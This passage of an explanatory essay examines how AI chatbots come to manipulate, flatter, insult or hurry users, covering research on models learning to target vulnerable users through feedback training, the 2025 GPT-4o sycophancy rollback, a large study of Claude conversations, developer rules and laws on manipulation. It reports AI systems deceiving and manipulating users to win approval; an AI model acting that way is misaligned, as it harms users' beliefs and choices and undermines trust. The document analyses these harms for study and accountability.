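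The evidence for this cause is mostly indirect. Li and colleagues' models learned from invented conversations to undermine people. This shows that examples alone can teach the behaviour, but not that ordinary training text taught it to any product on the market.

Insults are the kind of pressure most likely to come from the text a model was trained on. In many online arguments, each message is ruder than the last, and a model that predicts likely text could continue a quarrel in the same way. Raters are unlikely to have rewarded Bing for calling a user stubborn or Gemini for telling a student to die, and there is no sign that anyone instructed the models to do so. Testing this explanation would require comparing the same model before and after each stage of training, which usually only the developer can do.

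### Training on what users like

In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses to a prompt, the developer's system scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can combine several signals, such as whether the response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users liked it. If a thumbs-up counts towards the score, a response that pleases users but misleads them can score well.

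Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users in realistic tasks, and the models reliably learned extreme manipulation and deception. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while treating everyone else properly.

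This makes the behaviour hard to find. If 2 per cent of users are vulnerable, a tester who reads 50 conversations chosen at random has a 36 per cent chance of seeing none that involve a vulnerable user. Williams and Carroll also tried further safety training and used LLM judges to filter out bad replies during training. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes by making the manipulation subtler.

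The users were simulated, and the researchers had made some of them easy to manipulate, so the experiment shows what this kind of training can produce, not what any company's training had produced. A real case followed about five months later, when OpenAI made several changes at once, one of which involved user feedback. Because of the other changes, the case wasn't a replication of the experiment.

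### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was behaving badly. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Besides flattery, OpenAI lists "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" among the updated model's faults. Urging impulsive actions is close to giving an urgent command, so a system that aims to please can also end up hurrying people.

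OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial but had increased sycophancy in combination. One added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as a new reward signal. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the effects worse. In its first statement, reproduced in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI explained more briefly that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* adds that even an attempt to make the default personality supportive can have unintended side effects.

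Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. But its automated tests generally looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. It chose the users' approval over the testers' impressions and released the update. It later called this "the wrong call" and promised to let problems with a model's personality block a launch, even when the measurements look good.

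Restoring the old version didn't solve the problem, because the fault existed before the update made it worse. Allan Brooks's conversation about pi began on 6 May, a week after the rollback, and ChatGPT flattered him for three weeks. OpenAI kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT until February 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

### Instructions and business aims

An operator can make an assistant pressure users by telling it to. In the experiments by Sabour, Akbulut and their colleagues, a secret goal in the system prompt was enough to make an assistant steer people. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, acknowledges that users may not know such instructions exist and may have different goals from the business that wrote them.

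Business aims can also influence a model without any written instruction. The contrast between Flourish and the other companion apps suggests this, though one app can't prove it. A/B tests may be one way it happens. OpenAI's tests measure usage patterns as well as ratings, and a company that always keeps the version people use most may select for hooks that nobody asked for.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". In the same month, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce teasers such as "You'll never believe…", which resemble the "one more thing" reply that kept people talking to Jessie. OpenAI didn't explain in the release note where the teasers came from. The model could have copied them from web headlines, or learned them because users rated them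 highly or replied to them more often. So an outsider can't tell from the wording whether a teaser has a commercial motive or is an accident.

### What users ask for: 1.5 million conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, suggests that users often invite the influence. Claude.ai is Anthropic's consumer product, and Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, so this is partly a company's study of its own product. To protect users' privacy, the team used Claude models to classify the conversations and summarise groups of them.

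The researchers looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would leave someone with false beliefs or lead them to judge or act against their own values. They rated each of these three risks from none to severe.

| Kind of risk | What creates it | What counts as severe |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The assistant confirms or supplies a false picture of reality | Confirming a delusion or inventing information |
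| Distorted value judgements | The user hands moral judgements to the assistant | Relying on its moral guidance systematically |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over decisions that depend on personal values | Handing over many decisions in several areas of life |

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two severe risks were rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. At 100 million conversations a day, 0.076 per cent would be about 76,000.

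Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use.

These figures measure risk to users' autonomy, not how often the assistant pressured them, and users invited much of that risk themselves. For value judgements and actions, the severe rating depends largely on what the user does. A user who asks the assistant to word every text to her new boyfriend, and sends each one unchanged, could receive a high rating even if the assistant never hurried, flattered or frightened her.

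Some of the researchers' findings do match the seven forms. Conversations most often distorted beliefs through sycophantic validation, such as answering a story about stalkers with "CONFIRMED". False precision, or giving exact answers about things nobody can know, was the second most common way, and outright fabrication was less common. When users handed over decisions, assistants also gave direct commands such as "do this now", but less often than they gave complete scripts.

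Many of the verdicts were about people who weren't in the conversation. Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them, having heard only one side. The users had asked questions like "am I wrong" and "does he love me", and they rarely disputed the answers. In a fairer reply, the assistant would say which behaviour sounds worrying and what it can't know without the partner's account. But if the user describes being hit, the assistant should treat that as dangerous even without hearing from the partner.

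Users also gave the assistant authority it hadn't claimed. Most often they treated it as an expert or mentor, but some called it "Master" and asked permission for everyday decisions. Severe cases of this were much rarer than signs of severe vulnerability, which appeared in about one conversation in 300. The assistant could leave a user's mistaken belief in place just by continuing the conversation, without making a false claim of its own, such as saying it was a doctor.

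A few conversations showed that the risk had become real. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs, and some ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In another 0.018 per cent, users had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they later regretted. Some wrote, "It wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because most people don't go back to tell a chatbot that its advice went wrong.

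### Why approval is a poor safeguard

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 user-rated conversations. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users had adopted false beliefs. The share was below average when users showed that they had acted or judged against their own values, probably because many already regretted it. Users can therefore reward a harmful response with a thumbs-up before they notice the harm.

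Instead of training on raw ratings alone, developers often use a preference model, a second model that has learned to predict which replies people prefer. The team tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, collected 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the preference model to select the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger groups. The share of disempowering replies among those selected barely changed as the groups grew, whereas it should have fallen if the preference model scored such replies lower.

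This preference model didn't reliably penalise the behaviour, but it didn't strongly reward it either, which is better than the users' ratings alone would have suggested. The prompts were artificial, and the grader sometimes classified similar replies differently. The result supports adding a specific penalty to training, but it is weak evidence about how often Claude behaves this way.

The risks also increased in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the increase continued over several months, which doesn't fit a sudden change of model very well. People may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Users may also have left fewer ratings about basic mistakes as models made fewer of them, so troubling conversations became a larger share of those rated. The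 researchers don't attribute the rise to any single cause.

The main analysis has weaknesses too. It covers one product and looks at each conversation separately, so it can't follow a user who returns every night. More than 95 per cent of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and a rating of "moderate" counts as close enough to "severe".

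### What the developers' own rules say

OpenAI's Model Spec, last revised on 18 August 2026, gives each rule a level of authority. Nobody outside OpenAI can override rules at the highest levels. The instructions of operators, whom OpenAI calls developers, rank below these, followed by users' instructions and then by guidelines that context can change without an explicit instruction.

The October 2025 edition commits OpenAI to not letting its models be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or for "undermining human autonomy". It also added a section at the highest level, "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. This section covers the message that told Zane Shamblin he owed nobody his presence, though OpenAI wrote the section after his death. The August 2026 revision added "Be clear about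 capabilities and limits", which would have covered ChatGPT's invented report to OpenAI.

Most of OpenAI's other relevant rules, including those on honesty, objectivity and sycophancy, are defaults that explicit instructions can override. The rule against abuse is also a default, so a user can ask for a roast. Letting users override these rules is sensible, but letting operators do so is riskier because the user may never see the instruction. OpenAI promises not to use its own system messages to compromise objectivity in ChatGPT, but it only encourages other businesses to adopt equivalent principles, subject to its usage policies.

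OpenAI defends this latitude by arguing that businesses that restrict their users too much will lose them to competitors. This argument works for restrictions that users notice but poorly for manipulation, since most of Sabour's participants called the assistants that were steering them helpful.

Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, Claude should change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound argument, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. Claude should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and should protect users' ability to reason for themselves. If it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, it should take that as a warning sign. This is close to asking whether the influence would still work if the person knew about it.

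The constitution is also stricter with operators. They may restrict what Claude helps with or give it a persona, but they may not have it manipulate users against the users' own interests, for example through "false urgency, exploiting emotions, or threats". They also may not have it demean users in ways the users wouldn't want. On paper, this protects the bank's customer better than a default that the bank can switch off.

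Neither document shows how a model behaves. The conversations in Sharma's study came from the company that wrote the constitution, although they took place the month before that version appeared. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, partly because training can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour and can't cover every situation. It says it treats behaviour taught by accident as a serious bug.

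### What the law forbids

Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. The main ban has several conditions, and a case must meet all of them:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. These have the aim or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
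3. The person therefore makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm to that person or others, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, and it also applies only when the harm is significant. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

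"Purposefully" seems to require intent, but the words "or the effect" in the second condition suggest that intent isn't needed. The Act's preamble says that nobody need have intended the harm. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 go further and recognise that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or from human feedback that it can game through manipulation. The guidelines don't bind the courts, which have the final say on what the Act means.

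The harm condition excludes most of the replies in the savings example. A false midnight deadline might well meet the first three conditions, but the saver would usually lose only some interest and convenience. The case would be much stronger if an assistant in an EU country drove someone into three weeks of delusion, as Brooks describes.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, commits signatories that develop the most capable models to assess and reduce the risk of "harmful manipulation". Its definition covers manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. A single reply that pressures a user not to end a conversation is too small to count, but a model that discouraged millions of people from checking its claims might qualify.

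Older consumer law is sometimes more useful. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 forbids traders to rush a decision by falsely claiming that an offer is available only for a very limited time. It also forbids the guilt appeal of telling a consumer that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk if she doesn't buy. Neither ban requires significant harm. But the directive covers businesses that are promoting or selling something, so it may not help a user whose assistant isn't selling anything.

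In the United States, the first state laws on companion chatbots deal mainly with disclosure and suicide. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a person. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements and adds break reminders for users the operator knows are minors. Neither law bans chatbots from making adults feel guilty for saying goodbye. California's Assembly Bill 489 prohibits AI products from implying that they hold a healthcare licence. Washington State's House Bill 2225, from 2026, addresses emotional pressure most directly. Its list of manipulative techniques for minors includes excessive praise meant to build attachment, and simulated loneliness, guilt or distress when the user wants to leave.

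China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 prohibited verbal abuse and emotional manipulation that damage users' health or dignity, and false promises that seriously affect what users do. It also required companion services to let users leave easily. Only the final rules bind companies, but the draft shows that the regulator considered emotional pressure from the start.

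| Rule | Forms it reaches most clearly | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Flattery, unfounded confidence, false authority, insults, isolation from other people | Explicit instructions can override many defaults |
| Anthropic's constitution | All seven, though it names only some | The company enforces it on itself |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Any form that distorts a decision | Requires significant harm |
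| EU Code of Practice | Any form, at very large scale | Individual cases |
| EU consumer law | False deadlines, some guilt appeals | Advice with no commercial purpose |
| New York's law and California's Senate Bill 243 | None directly | Pressure on adults |
| California's Assembly Bill 489 | False authority in healthcare | Other professions |
| Washington's House Bill 2225 | Guilt, flattery and isolation, for minors | Adults |
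| China's draft rules | Guilt, insults, false promises | Unfounded confidence |

### Responsibility without intent

People can be responsible for harm they didn't intend. A restaurant that poisons its customers is still responsible even if no cook meant to hurt them. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot, whether or not a program can manipulate anyone in the strict sense.

A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him. The decision was on a small claim and binds no other court, but its reasoning is sound, because Air Canada chose to put the chatbot on its website and customers had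 no reason to doubt it. Since January 2026, California has also barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, though they can still argue that its reply didn't cause the harm.

Responsibility should depend mainly on who could have prevented the reply. Suppose the bank's assistant tells the saver that she is letting her daughter down by keeping her old account. If the bank used its system prompt to instruct the assistant to discourage hesitation, the bank is chiefly responsible, and the developer shares the responsibility if it allows such prompts. If the prompt was harmless and the model writes such lines for many businesses, the developer is mainly at fault because it chose the training signals. The bank also becomes responsible if customers complain and it does nothing.

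Developers can't foresee every sentence a model will write. This is their best defence, and a good reason not to punish every lapse, since a company that feared blame for each one might produce an assistant that refuses to give a firm answer about anything. But developers are still responsible for measuring how often lapses happen. If one goodbye in ten thousand is worded to make the user feel guilty, the developer can't predict who will receive it, but it can discover the rate and reduce it. And since Williams and Carroll's experiment and the GPT-4o update, no developer can plausibly claim ignorance of what training on users' approval might do. OpenAI accepted in May 2025 that interpreting this feedback correctly was "ultimately our responsibility".

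Users are responsible for what they ask for, within limits. A user who requests a roast can't complain that it was rude, but asking "am I wrong?" about a quarrel doesn't make a user responsible for a judgement with no basis. The more a user trusts the assistant, the more careful it should be, because a trusting user is less likely to catch a mistake.

She is also in the worst position to prove what went wrong, because she has only the message, while the developer has the training records and the operator has the system prompt. The companies should therefore have to explain a harmful reply. A revised EU directive on product liability, which member states must apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, partly addresses this. It treats software as a product, doesn't require an injured person to prove negligence, and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. It covers medically recognised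 psychological harm, so it could help someone in Brooks's position. The saver would still have to rely on other law, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses.
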